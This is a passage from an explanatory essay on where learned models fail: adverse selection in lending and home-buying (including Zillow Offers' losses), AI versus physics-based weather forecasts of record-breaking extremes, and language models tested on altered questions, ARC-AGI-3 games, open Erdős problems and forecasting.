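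The bank could find out by lending to some of the people it would normally refuse, but in this example each such loan would lose 750 dollars on average. Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a cheaper method for places where cases reach decision-makers more or less at random. Lenient officers approve some of the people whom strict officers would refuse, so their files contain some of the missing outcomes. But no officer's files show what would have happened to the applicants whom every officer refuses.

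The example also assumes that the officer learned something useful from her questions. If she had refused people at random, there would have been fewer records, but they would not have been misleading. The example does not show whether people generally use private information well.

### A buyer whose average error is zero

The people on the other side of a deal can also do the selecting. Suppose a company buys houses at a price set by a model. Among houses that look identical in the records, half are worth 310,000 dollars and half 290,000. The model offers 300,000 for each, which is right on average.

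The owners know which kind they have. Owners of the better houses turn the offer down, while owners of the worse ones accept. The company ends up paying 300,000 for houses worth 290,000. If $V$ is what a house is worth and $\hat v$ is the offer,

$$\mathbb{E}[V-\hat v]=0,\qquad \mathbb{E}[V-\hat v\mid \text{the owner accepts}]=-10{,}000.$$

Economists call this *adverse selection*. Nothing has changed in the housing market, and more records with the same fields wouldn't help, because 300,000 is already the best estimate those fields allow. If the company offered 290,000 instead, it would stop losing money, but it would make no profit on the houses it bought and would never get a better house.

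A business like this can work if owners will pay for a quick sale. If half of the owners of better houses are in enough of a hurry to accept 10,000 dollars less than their house is worth, then out of every 100 owners, 50 with worse houses and 25 with better ones will accept. The average house the company buys is then worth about 296,700 dollars, so it loses about 3,300 on each, which it might recover through a fee. If houses then start to sell within days on the open market, those 25 owners have no reason to accept, and the loss per house goes back up to 10,000 even though the model's error hasn't changed.

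### What the real buyers did

Companies with this business model are called iBuyers. They make a cash offer within hours, buy the house, and list it for resale. *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) studies them in five American markets, including Phoenix and Las Vegas, using data from 2013 to 2018 that cover more than 6,000 iBuyer purchases and sales.

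A house's recorded features, together with its postcode and the date, explained over 80% of the variation in prices for iBuyer deals, compared with 68% for other sales. The study's explanation is that ordinary buyers also respond to things that are hard to code, such as the view, the quality of a nearby park or a neighbour's neglected house. The gap could also arise because iBuyers chose more uniform houses. They were selective even in areas where they were active, buying nothing from the quarter of houses that were hardest to price. On the houses they did buy, their returns were lowest where pricing was difficult.

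Within those limits, iBuyers made a gross profit, reselling houses for about 5% more than they had paid. Much of this came from sellers who accepted about 3.6% less than comparable houses fetched, or roughly $9,000, in return for a faster sale. So missing facts don't always ruin a company that relies on a model, provided the company knows where those facts matter most and avoids those cases.

Sending someone to inspect each house carefully can take away most of the speed that customers are paying for. Buchak and colleagues simulated something close to this, using a model fitted to the same market data. A company that matched the iBuyers' accuracy but took ten days longer to close a deal would have a market share below 1%, compared with about 5% for the iBuyers. A fast company with much poorer valuations would have less than 2%. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions.

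The simulation also covered a hot market, in which an ordinary sale takes about 30 days. In that market, roughly 80% of the houses that the company's valuation had marked as good would turn out to be bad. Tomasz Piskorski, one of the study's four economists, writes in an article for Columbia Business School that a valuation error of just above 5% can be enough to cause this kind of selection.

### Zillow Offers

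Zillow runs the most visited property website in the United States, which shows automatic estimates of home values. In 2018 it began buying houses through a service called Zillow Offers. The service stopped buying for part of 2020 because of the pandemic, then grew quickly. According to its annual report for 2021 (*Form 10-K*), Zillow sold 5,337 homes in 2020 and 15,436 in 2021.

On an earnings call in November 2021, Zillow's managers explained that the company had to predict each house's price three to six months ahead because it needed time to renovate and resell it. They reported that the return per home had fallen from a gain of 5.76% to an expected loss of 5% to 7% (Zillow, 2021).

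Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032. On 18 October Zillow announced that it would sign no more contracts that year, citing a shortage of renovation capacity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) wrote that it soon became clear that Zillow had overpaid for houses in a "frothy" market. On 2 November Zillow (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its staff. It also wrote down the value of its houses by about 304 million dollars, because it had bought them for more than it now expected to sell them for. For the whole of 2021, write-downs came to 407.9 million dollars, and the division that contained Zillow Offers lost 881.5 million dollars before tax.

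Three explanations are on offer, and they point to different remedies.

Zillow's own explanation was mainly about the market. Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021) quotes its chief executive, Rich Barton, as saying that the company's error rate had been "far more volatile than we thought possible". This is the distribution shift described in the previous section, except that Zillow needed to predict the shift before it happened. Buchak and colleagues note that prices rose in most places during 2021, but Zillow seems to have expected them to rise faster. In October its forecast for the national market was well above those of other firms, which ranged from 2.2% to 5.3% in Fortune's comparison (2021). A month later it may have been too pessimistic. It expected to lose another $240 to $265 million on houses in the fourth quarter, but its write-downs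 for the year were only about $104 million above the third quarter's figure. The Real Deal's *Zillow reports $880M loss on failed home-flipping business* (2022) says that Zillow sold the remaining houses faster and at much smaller losses than it had expected. It still lost about $25,000 on each, before interest.

The second explanation is missing local facts. At the end of 2021, the median error of Zillow's public estimate was 2.65% for homes for sale and 7.26% for other homes. Part of the gap probably comes from the asking price, which reflects what the owner and the agent know about the house. An iBuyer typically deals with owners who haven't listed yet, so the homes it buys are usually in the group with the larger error. Adverse selection should also have been at its worst in a market like that of summer 2021. In June, the typical home found a buyer in under 30 days in about 67% of American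 metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year earlier. The economists' model therefore implied that Zillow should have shrunk, but it grew.

The third explanation is that management chose that expansion. Other companies faced the same market. RealTrends (2021) quotes Glenn Kelman, the head of the property company Redfin, as saying that his firm began to lower its offers in March 2021 because it expected price growth to slow. By June it was assuming that houses would lose value before it could list them. Redfin sold 388 homes in the third quarter and roughly broke even on its property division. HousingWire's *Groundhog day Opendoor keeps growing and losing money* (2021) reports that Opendoor, the largest iBuyer, sold 5,988 homes and lost 57 million dollars across the whole company. Zillow sold about half as many as Opendoor, and its home-buying division lost 422 million dollars before tax. The Wall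 Street Journal reported in November 2021, citing unnamed sources, that Zillow had given its human pricing staff less say over the algorithm's offers as it tried to buy faster. Zillow did not include this in its stated reasons for closing.

A total write-down can't show how much each explanation contributed. Later sale prices for the houses whose owners turned Zillow down would help. If those houses sold for more than Zillow had offered while the ones it bought sold for less, selection contributed to the losses. If both groups sold for less, the forecasts were too high for both. On the published evidence, the forecasting error and the pace of buying are the best supported explanations. Buying three houses for every one sold also made forecasting harder, since a house that waits for renovation has to be priced further ahead. Missing facts probably added to the losses, but they can't by themselves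 explain the timing, because the same facts were missing in the years when iBuyers made a gross profit.

Pricing staff who knew a neighbourhood might have spotted a bad house, but noticing that a forecast was too high was a job for whoever set the buying targets. Redfin's managers anticipated the slowdown, but one correct prediction is weak evidence that people forecast prices better than models, and Redfin closed its home-buying service in 2022.

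### What examples can teach

Machines can learn some things that nobody has written down. A programmer has to state the rules of a task, and for many tasks nobody can. The economist David Autor named this problem in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) and described two ways around it. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until the task needs little judgement, as they do in a factory, or a program can learn the task from examples. Autor was cautious about learning from examples, but it has advanced a great deal since then. In his column, Kambhampati points out that computers learned to recognise faces and voices once labelled examples became plentiful, although people still can't explain how they do it themselves.

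The best evidence from a workplace is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company. The company gave its agents an assistant that read their chats with customers and suggested replies. Its developers had trained it on earlier chats and their outcomes. Agents got access at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

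With the assistant, agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most, in both speed and quality. The most skilled got slightly faster, but their quality fell slightly. Less skilled agents also began to write more like skilled ones, as one would expect if the assistant had passed on the best agents' habits, which nobody had to write down. The gains were largest on moderately rare problems, where an agent had little experience but the training data still contained enough examples. This is some evidence that such systems can help with more than routine cases, though it does not show that they help with novel problems, which have no past examples.

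Customer support is an unusually favourable setting, however, and a model that prices houses has none of its advantages. The job takes place almost entirely in text, so the record contains nearly everything the agent saw and did. Finished chats have an outcome, and nobody has screened out the failures, as loan officers do. An agent also read each suggestion before the customer did.

Kambhampati thinks the problem has now reversed. Computers used to have only the knowledge that people could state, and he argues that their builders now refuse to give them that knowledge even when it is available. He cites a system that learned to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples although the rules are simple, and businesses that turn their written procedures into data so that a model can learn the procedures from the data. He compares this to a new employee who won't take advice about how the company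 works and insists on finding out by watching. The comparison fits language models less well now that an operator can give them a written procedure in plain English. It still describes models that learn only from columns of past cases, such as a credit-scoring formula that can't take in the loan officer's news about the factory.

In Collins's terms, the reply covers a good deal of relational knowledge, since people could have written down the best agents' habits but hadn't. It also covers somatic skill where the skill leaves a trace that a machine can record, as speech and faces do. The machine doesn't have to work the way a body does. The bread machine, for example, kneads dough without hands.

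Language models write fluently after training on text, without living in a society. This is surprising because Collins used language as a main example of collective knowledge, which he said people learn only by living in a society. That claim now looks too strong. However, the models learn a society's habits as of the date of the text, and those habits continue to change.

Records often leave out what people keep secret. Collins counted secrets as relational knowledge, because the people who hold them could state them but choose not to. A homeowner with a bad roof could describe the problem, but he has good reason to keep quiet while an offer is pending. A model can learn from past sales how often similar houses have bad roofs. To find out about this one, the buyer needs an inspection or a seller who has to answer the question.

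## Forecasts of record-breaking weather

When a model misprices a loan or a house, it is hard to tell whether the case was new or the records left something out. These causes are easier to separate in weather forecasting, because forecasters have the temperature readings and instruments measure the outcome whatever the forecast was. Models that calculate from physical laws and models that learn from past weather also forecast the same days. A day hotter than any in the training data is therefore a fairly clean test of *extrapolation*, or prediction beyond the range of past cases. Both kinds of model run on computers, though, so the test does not compare machines with human forecasters.

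### Two kinds of model

A physics-based model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, uses equations of motion to calculate its state a few minutes later, and repeats this step until it reaches the day being forecast. The equations apply whether or not the weather exceeds a historical record. But the model's builders have to approximate processes too small for its grid, such as the rising air in a thundercloud, and an approximation that works on ordinary days may work less well on extreme ones.

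A learned model starts from a similar estimate, but a neural network produces the next state. Developers usually fit the network to several decades of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes ERA5 by combining old observations with a physics model. Learned models are fast and, on average, very good. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 papers, reports that Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics forecast, on 90% of 1,380 measures. Those measures are averages over the whole globe and every day of the test, so record-breaking days hardly affect them.

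Small errors in the starting estimate grow quickly, so forecasters also run *ensembles*, which are sets of forecasts, called members, that begin from slightly different states or include small random changes. ECMWF's physics ensemble has 50 members. If 10 of them forecast a temperature above 40 °C, the ensemble gives that outcome a 20% chance. Learned models can also produce ensembles, for example by taking random numbers as input.

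### Storms taken out of the training data

The most direct way to test extrapolation is to remove something from the training data and see whether the model can still predict it. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, an early learned model, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained some versions on all the weather from 1979 to 2015, and others on the same data with every Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclone removed, either worldwide or only in the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They tested the versions on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

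All versions were about equally accurate on global weather, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed that anything was missing. But the model trained without strong storms anywhere could not accurately forecast the Category 5 storms. Its training data included many weaker cyclones, but it did not extrapolate from them to stronger storms. Results were more promising when strong storms were missing from only one region, because the model could apply some of what it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

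The second result is *transfer*, which is easy to mistake for extrapolation. In the earlier reweighting notation, $p(x)$ may be zero for one place but well above zero for the world as a whole. A bank can likewise draw on records from other branches when an applicant is unlike anyone at his own branch but resembles hundreds of customers elsewhere.

Dubai's rainfall in April 2024 is the best-known example. It was roughly twice the largest amount in the training data for the region, yet GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's learned model, forecast it up to eight days ahead. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026), a second study from Sun's group that Messori and colleagues summarise, attributes this success to similar weather systems elsewhere in the world in the models' training data. On this explanation, the forecast was extrapolation only relative to Dubai's own records.

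### The records of 2020

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested learned models on many records at once. For every grid cell on land and every calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. They then collected every value from 2020 that broke one of these records. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can account for many of the heat records because it covers many cells for several days.

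Over all days, GraphCast and another learned model, FuXi, mostly had smaller errors than HRES. On record-breaking weather, however, HRES did better than all the learned models at almost every *lead time*, the interval between making a forecast and the moment it is for. The learned models forecast too few records and made them too mild. The size of this underestimate grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. Tests on 2018 showed the same pattern.

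Zhang and colleagues explained this as a failure to extrapolate. On their account, learned models interpolate between past weather patterns, while physical laws also hold in conditions that nobody has recorded. They expected learned ensembles to have similar trouble because these are trained on the same history. Sebastian Engelke, a co-author, said in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable".

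### Why a mean forecast misses a record

In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, disputed this explanation. Many learned models that issue a single forecast learn by minimising squared error, and the forecast $c$ with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes $Y$:

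$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-c)^2\big]=\operatorname{Var}(Y)+\big(\mathbb{E}[Y]-c\big)^2.$$

Suppose the July record in some town is 38 °C, and ten equally likely highs for next Tuesday are 35, 35, 36, 36, 36, 37, 37, 38, 39 and 41 °C. Their mean is 37 °C, so a model perfectly trained to minimise squared error would forecast 37 °C, below the record. Its expected squared error would be 3.2, compared with 7.2 for a forecast of 39 °C, so training discourages the higher forecast. An ensemble with these ten members keeps information that the mean discards, including the 20% chance of a new record and the possibility of 41 °C.

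The same numbers can produce the growing shortfall. Over many such Tuesdays, a fifth would break the record, and the average high on those days would be 40. A perfect mean forecast would be three degrees too low on those days, and four degrees too low on the days that reached 41. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) makes the general argument that even an ideal mean forecast will look worse as days are selected more strictly for having turned out extreme. A forecaster who predicted 40 every Tuesday would look excellent on record days but raise a false alarm on the other four Tuesdays in five. Statisticians call this problem the *forecaster's dilemma*.

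HRES is a single simulation, so its extremes have not been averaged out. Wessel and colleagues found that on record days in 2022, HRES was warmer than the mean of ECMWF's ensemble in more than 80% of cases and had a much smaller error. So the physics ensemble also looks poor on records when it is reduced to its mean, even though it uses the same physical laws as HRES.

Averaging may not explain the whole gap. Zhang and colleagues found the largest difference at short lead times, when possible futures have had little time to diverge and averaging should matter least. The choice of reference data probably contributes. Researchers commonly score learned models against ERA5, but HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, its own estimate of the weather when a forecast starts. Zhang and colleagues did this too, but they also scored HRES and versions of the learned models for everyday use against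 the operational analysis, and HRES still performed better.

Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the 2020 forecasts using two references, ERA5 and the operational analysis. For record heat and cold two days ahead, the learned models had smaller errors than HRES when measured against ERA5, but larger errors when measured against the operational analysis. For observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference. The evidence against single learned forecasts is therefore stronger for wind than for temperature.

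### Misses and false alarms

Zhang himself helped to show how much depends on the scoring. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES with three learned models on the records of 2022, using the operational analysis for all of them. One of the three was Aurora, from Microsoft. For heat, over lead times from one to ten days, they found:

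| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES scored better than the learned models when the researchers counted only the days on which a record was broken, as the earlier study did in its main comparison. The learned models scored better at longer lead times when false alarms counted more heavily than misses. Biegert and colleagues also measured separately how well each forecast distinguished likely records from unlikely ones and how far its numbers were off. This showed that the models contained roughly the same information about extremes, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. An earlier paper, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme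 Events* (2026), applied the same statistical adjustment to every model and found GraphCast and FuXi the most informative in most settings, including for records.

The better forecast depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake, as with the two banks' cut-offs. A city that can open cooling centres cheaply might prefer HRES, which misses fewer heat records than Aurora. For an expensive measure such as closing factories, Aurora's lower rate of false alarms might matter more. Messori and colleagues describe a study of HRES and AIFS that found this trade-off for temperature and wind.

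### Ensembles on record heat

An ensemble avoids much of this difficulty because it gives a probability. Wessel and colleagues compared ECMWF's physics ensemble with two learned ones, Google's WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, for temperatures over land in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of heat records lay above every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen. Even with a perfect ensemble of 50 members, about 2% of all outcomes should lie above the highest member, and the share is larger among days chosen because they were hot.

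When London broke its heat record on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than any of the 50 members of the physics-based ensemble had predicted, both 36 hours and 12 hours ahead. The learned ensembles, especially WeatherGen, gave a substantial probability to temperatures close to the actual one. In Brussels, however, the learned ensembles at first forecast temperatures that were too high.

Much of the physics ensemble's problem was that its members' forecasts were too close together and often too cool. To correct this, the researchers fitted a simple formula for each grid cell to the ensemble's forecasts from 2018 and 2019, then applied it to 2022. The share of records that exceeded every member's forecast fell to between 9% and 16%, about the same as for WeatherNext 2. A correction learned from two ordinary years of weather therefore helped a physics model forecast records. It also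 produced false alarms, since the corrected ensemble forecast about 39% more records than occurred.

The Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, reflects both kinds of mistake. In forecasts three days ahead, the correction improved the score for records by 14%, and WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the uncorrected ensemble. WeatherNext 2 was also well calibrated on records, forecasting about as many as occurred.

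These results use the operational analysis as the truth, but it often disagrees with ERA5 about which cases are records. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 cases of record heat and the operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. Against ERA5, the two learned ensembles lost much of their advantage, and three days ahead the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records. Because of this disagreement, the researchers also tested the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, whose measurements are closest to what people on the ground experience. The learned ensembles did better again, but by a smaller margin than against the operational analysis. They missed 50% to 52% of station records entirely, meaning that the record lay above every ensemble member, while the physics ensemble missed 62% to 63%.

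Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on the same year with a coarser grid. Measured against ERA5, all four beat the physics ensemble on record heat and cold at every lead time from two to ten days. For wind, three did better than the physics ensemble at the level of the old record, but two of those lost their advantage for more extreme winds at longer lead times. The fourth, a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast, was 29% worse than the physics ensemble on wind two days ahead.

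For heat far beyond the old record, the learned ensembles' advantage over the physics ensemble grew to between 55% and 62%. This is limited evidence of extrapolation, because such heat occurred in only 28 cases and nearly all of the improvement came from avoiding false alarms. The physics ensemble had forecast such heat about eight times too often. In the 28 cases where it occurred, WeatherNext 2 had an 18% larger error than the physics ensemble.

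Messori and colleagues still judge physics-based models to be better at forecasting records. They reviewed only peer-reviewed work, in which almost every test of records used single forecasts from models trained to minimise squared error. The October studies, which are preprints about newer systems, weaken the claim that learned models cannot forecast records, at least for temperature. But they cover a single year, and Wessel and colleagues looked only at heat. ECMWF has also increased the resolution of its ensemble since then.

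The October studies also don't separate extrapolation from transfer. A July temperature near 40 °C was new for London, but the training data contain many such days in Spain and Iraq. London's heat may have depended on local conditions that had no precedent, or it may have resembled a heatwave somewhere else. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out limits to extrapolation, and recommend more experiments that remove extreme events from the training data. Sun's group did this with an older model that issues single forecasts. Repeating the experiment with a recent ensemble would show whether the failure came from the missing storms or from how the model represented uncertainty.

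### Cyclones in the right place with weak winds

Tropical cyclones are a harder test because their strongest winds occur in a small area. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on cyclones from 2025. They made a probability map from the cyclone positions forecast by the ensemble's members and checked how much probability it gave to the storm's actual position. FGN did better than ECMWF's physics ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms, and an operational version of GenCast did better than the physics ensemble for 78%. They left out 12 other storms because too few members of at least one ensemble contained a recognisable cyclone that matched the real one.

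Both learned models made the peak winds too weak, while the physics ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. The training data may be partly responsible, though squared error can't be, since neither model learns to output a mean. Both models learned from ERA5, which underestimates the strongest cyclone winds, before their developers adjusted them with the operational analysis. Chalumeau and colleagues suspect that this early training still affects the forecasts. If so, the weak winds come at least partly from an inaccurate record and would appear even in familiar kinds of storm.

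Learned models have also predicted position better than strength in other events. In December 2022 a cold front crossed the High Plains of the United States, and temperatures fell by more than 34 °C in twelve hours. Messori and colleagues report that, three to four days ahead, learned models predicted the front's position better than the physics models in routine use, which moved it too slowly. But the learned models did not reproduce its extreme temperature contrast. The researchers who studied the front speculated that the models had learned how fast such fronts usually move, which would have helped them predict its typical timing but not its unusual severity.

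Combining physics and AI models can use the strengths of both. For the floods in northern China in July 2023, a regional physics model that took the large-scale weather around its edges from an American physics model gave useful forecasts of areas with 400 millimetres of rain up to 3 days ahead. When it took the large-scale weather from Pangu-Weather, an AI model, its forecasts of these areas were useful up to 8.5 days ahead.

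### What the forecasters add

These comparisons mostly leave out the people who issue the warnings. Wessel and colleagues note that their corrected physics ensemble is only a stand-in for the process at a real forecasting centre, where meteorologists also use their judgement. For cyclone tracks, Messori and colleagues report that learned models generally beat physics models or official forecasts. Forecasters consult several models before issuing an official forecast, so such a comparison doesn't show how much their judgement contributed. Measuring that would require comparing each official forecast with the guidance the forecaster had at the time.

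When models disagree, forecasters can judge which one to rely on. *A historical record of four black rainstorm episodes in Hong Kong, China* (2025) describes such a case before the extreme rain of early August 2025. From 27 July, a version of Pangu-Weather repeatedly forecast 200 to 300 millimetres of rain a day near Hong Kong for 4 and 5 August, while ECMWF's physics model forecast less than 100 millimetres, and mostly 50 to 70. The persistence of the higher forecast gave the weather authorities enough confidence to warn the public early, and about that much rain fell. The forecasters chose correctly, but one case can't show how often they do so, or whether a fixed rule for combining the two forecasts would have done as well.

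## Language models on unfamiliar problems

Sun's group could test a weather model by removing strong storms from its training data. Outside researchers can rarely do this with a language model, because developers seldom publish the text it learned from. They look instead for problems whose answers can't be in that text. These problems test Felin and Holweg's argument that language models can't go beyond their data at all.

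### The case of heavier-than-air flight

Felin and Holweg argue that because a language model learns which words tend to go together, it makes a true statement only when the training data happen to favour that statement over the false alternatives. A model trained on the writings of Galileo's time would have put the earth at the centre of the universe, as most of the writers did.

They argue that people can believe something despite the evidence against it, and then find better evidence. Their main example is flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird heavier than 50 pounds could fly, and concluded that people never would. Lord Kelvin also thought flying machines were impossible. Otto Lilienthal, a German pioneer, died attempting to fly in 1896. In 1903, after another inventor had failed in front of a crowd, the New York Times estimated that success would take one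 million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew nine weeks after that failure. They had studied why earlier machines failed and how birds hold their wings in a turn, and their wind tunnel tests showed that some of Lilienthal's figures for lift were too high.

Felin and Holweg call this mismatch between a belief and the existing evidence a *data-belief asymmetry*. Felin and Mari Sako later used the phrase "counter-to-data" reasoning for much the same thing in their Communications of the ACM column that told the story of Airbnb. They added evidence that venture capital investors who relied on machine learning tended to favour startups that resembled earlier ones, and that these startups were less likely to become major successes.

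The flight example is weaker than it looks because Felin and Holweg, as they acknowledge, picked a belief that turned out to be right. They also acknowledge that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is ahead of its time or a delusion. Many inventors held their beliefs as firmly as the Wrights did and were wrong. A society gains from having some people like this, because one success can make up for many failures, but that is little reason to trust any particular person who overrules the evidence, such as a loan officer with a hunch.

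Felin and Holweg write that a language model cannot "generate new knowledge or solve new problems". They infer this from the fact that its outputs depend on its inputs, but the inference doesn't hold in general. A child who learns addition from a few hundred worked examples can add numbers that were in none of them, because she has learned a procedure. Only experiments can show whether a language model has learned procedures or just which answers go with which questions.

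### Changing the question

The early experiments changed questions that were probably in the model's training data so that the remembered answer would be wrong. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to add in base nine, where 27 plus 62 makes 100. It was almost perfect in ordinary arithmetic and much worse in base nine, though the researchers had checked that it understood what base nine was. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 decode a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of English words and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding steps were the same.

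*Communications of the ACM* describes a school puzzle in which Alice has four brothers and one sister, and the model must work out how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is two, because Alice is also his sister, but many models answered one. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to arithmetic problems. When a problem about picking kiwis mentioned that five of them were rather small, several models subtracted five. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi and colleagues took 68 medical exam questions and replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers". The accuracy of all six models they tested fell, by 9 to 38 percentage points.

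People often read such a drop as proof that a model can't reason, but a little algebra shows that this is too quick. Suppose a model recalls the answers to a share $r$ of the original questions and can work out a share $s$ of any others. If recall is useless on the altered questions, and these are no harder, its scores on the original and altered versions are

$$a_0=r+(1-r)s,\qquad a_1=s,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{a_0-a_1}{1-a_1}.$$

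A model that scores 90% on the original questions and 75% on the altered versions would have recalled 60% of the original answers. That much memorising makes the 90% misleading, but the model still worked out three quarters of the questions it could not have remembered. Felin and Holweg's premise is about what a model can do without a stored answer, so the 75% is the relevant figure and the size of the drop hardly matters.

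The formula can also mislead if the altered questions are harder, because some of the drop then has nothing to do with recall. "None of the other answers" is an awkward option for people too, since they must reject every alternative instead of recognising the right one. The column's shuffled-alphabet puzzle started a dispute of this kind. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the models had trouble counting positions in an unfamiliar list of letters, and that a version of GPT-4 that could count by writing and running code solved the puzzles about as well as people.

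Newer models do better. In the medical test, the two models trained to work through problems step by step, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost 9 and 16 points, while the other four lost at least 26. When the column appeared, people still beat every model on the ARC puzzles, created by the researcher François Chollet. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. Chollet keeps some of the puzzles off the internet, so no model can have learned their answers. By 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, had verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original set.

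Small changes to a question still affect whether models answer it correctly. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduces 544 elementary questions, with text and pictures, to test whether a model answers correctly every time across slight variations. In one, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Google reports that leading models improved significantly over six months, and is asking the public for more everyday questions that models still get wrong. A collection of such questions will always contain failures, so it is better for tracking progress than for estimating how often models fail in ordinary use.

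### Games without instructions

By the time models scored 98% on the original ARC puzzles, the format had been public for years. Each hidden puzzle was new, but developers could train on thousands like it. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, also removes the familiar format. The solver sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few possible actions, but gets no explanation of what the actions do or what counts as winning. It has to work out the rules by trying actions and watching what happens, then revise its understanding as later levels add new rules.

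People can solve all the environments without training. The best model at the release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The score depends on the square of the ratio between the number of actions in a human benchmark and the number the solver takes, so a system that takes ten times as many actions as the benchmark on a level earns 1% for that level. A score of 0.50% therefore doesn't mean that the model finished one game in 200. Blind trial and error earns very little under this scheme, which is reasonable in a test of whether the solver has understood the game.

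In September, ARC Prize measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% using its standard *harness*, the software through which a model receives information and takes actions. ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every company's models. On the same day, it also measured Astra at 99.9% using a different harness, which included features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context, the text available to it at each step. A long game produces more history than is useful, and what the model can do on move 300 depends on which earlier observations are still in its context. The 99.9% therefore measures Astra together with OpenAI's method of managing context. Someone who wants to know what the whole system can do may care more about that figure, but 62.7% is the one to use for comparing models, and the 99.9% can't be compared with the 0.50% from March.

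Even 62.7% is hard to reconcile with what Felin and Sako wrote. They described people as producing new data by intervening in the world, and added that "these steps cannot be automated." In ARC-AGI-3 the solver has to produce new data this way, on a very small scale. The scale does matter, because a move in the game takes almost no effort or resources, and the solver does not face a scientific consensus that the right answer is impossible.

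There is also evidence that models experiment too little when they have an easier choice. The research organisation Epoch AI had models play a card game with 32 basic types of deck. The models could use 80% of their runs for learning, so a sensible player would try many types. In those learning runs, each model's most-used type made up between 50% and 100% of the decks it tried, and newer models did not clearly try a wider range. Perhaps a model explores ARC-AGI-3 because nothing else works, and explores less when its first idea works fairly well. It would then resemble the investors in the column, who stayed close to what had succeeded before.

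### Problems nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics have no known answers, unlike the games, whose designers know the answers. They are therefore the most literal test of whether a model can solve problems whose solutions aren't in its data. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of them. Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra 68 that were still open, with a fixed budget, and it solved two.

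Before crediting a model with solving an open problem, one has to check that the problem was really open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he knew of no solution, and that the model had found published papers he had missed. The model's search of existing records was useful, but it produced no new solutions.

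If the two solutions are new, they show that a language model can solve some new problems, but not that it usually can, since it failed on 66 of 68. The low success rate doesn't show that people do better, because mathematicians had solved none of the 68, although some of these problems may have had little attention.

Felin and Holweg could answer that a new proof still recombines known methods. The column makes a similar point when it says that AI recombines "known data and patterns" while people make new associations. But most proofs by human mathematicians also combine known methods, so no result could count against this version of the claim without some way to tell a recombination from a new idea.

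### Events that had not happened yet

Forecasting tests language models on unfamiliar problems, because their training data cannot contain the answer if they make the forecast before the event. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searched the news and then estimated probabilities. Its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the combined forecasts of people on forecasting websites. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared language models with *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments. The superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute extended the trend and expected the models to match the superforecasters around the end of 2026.

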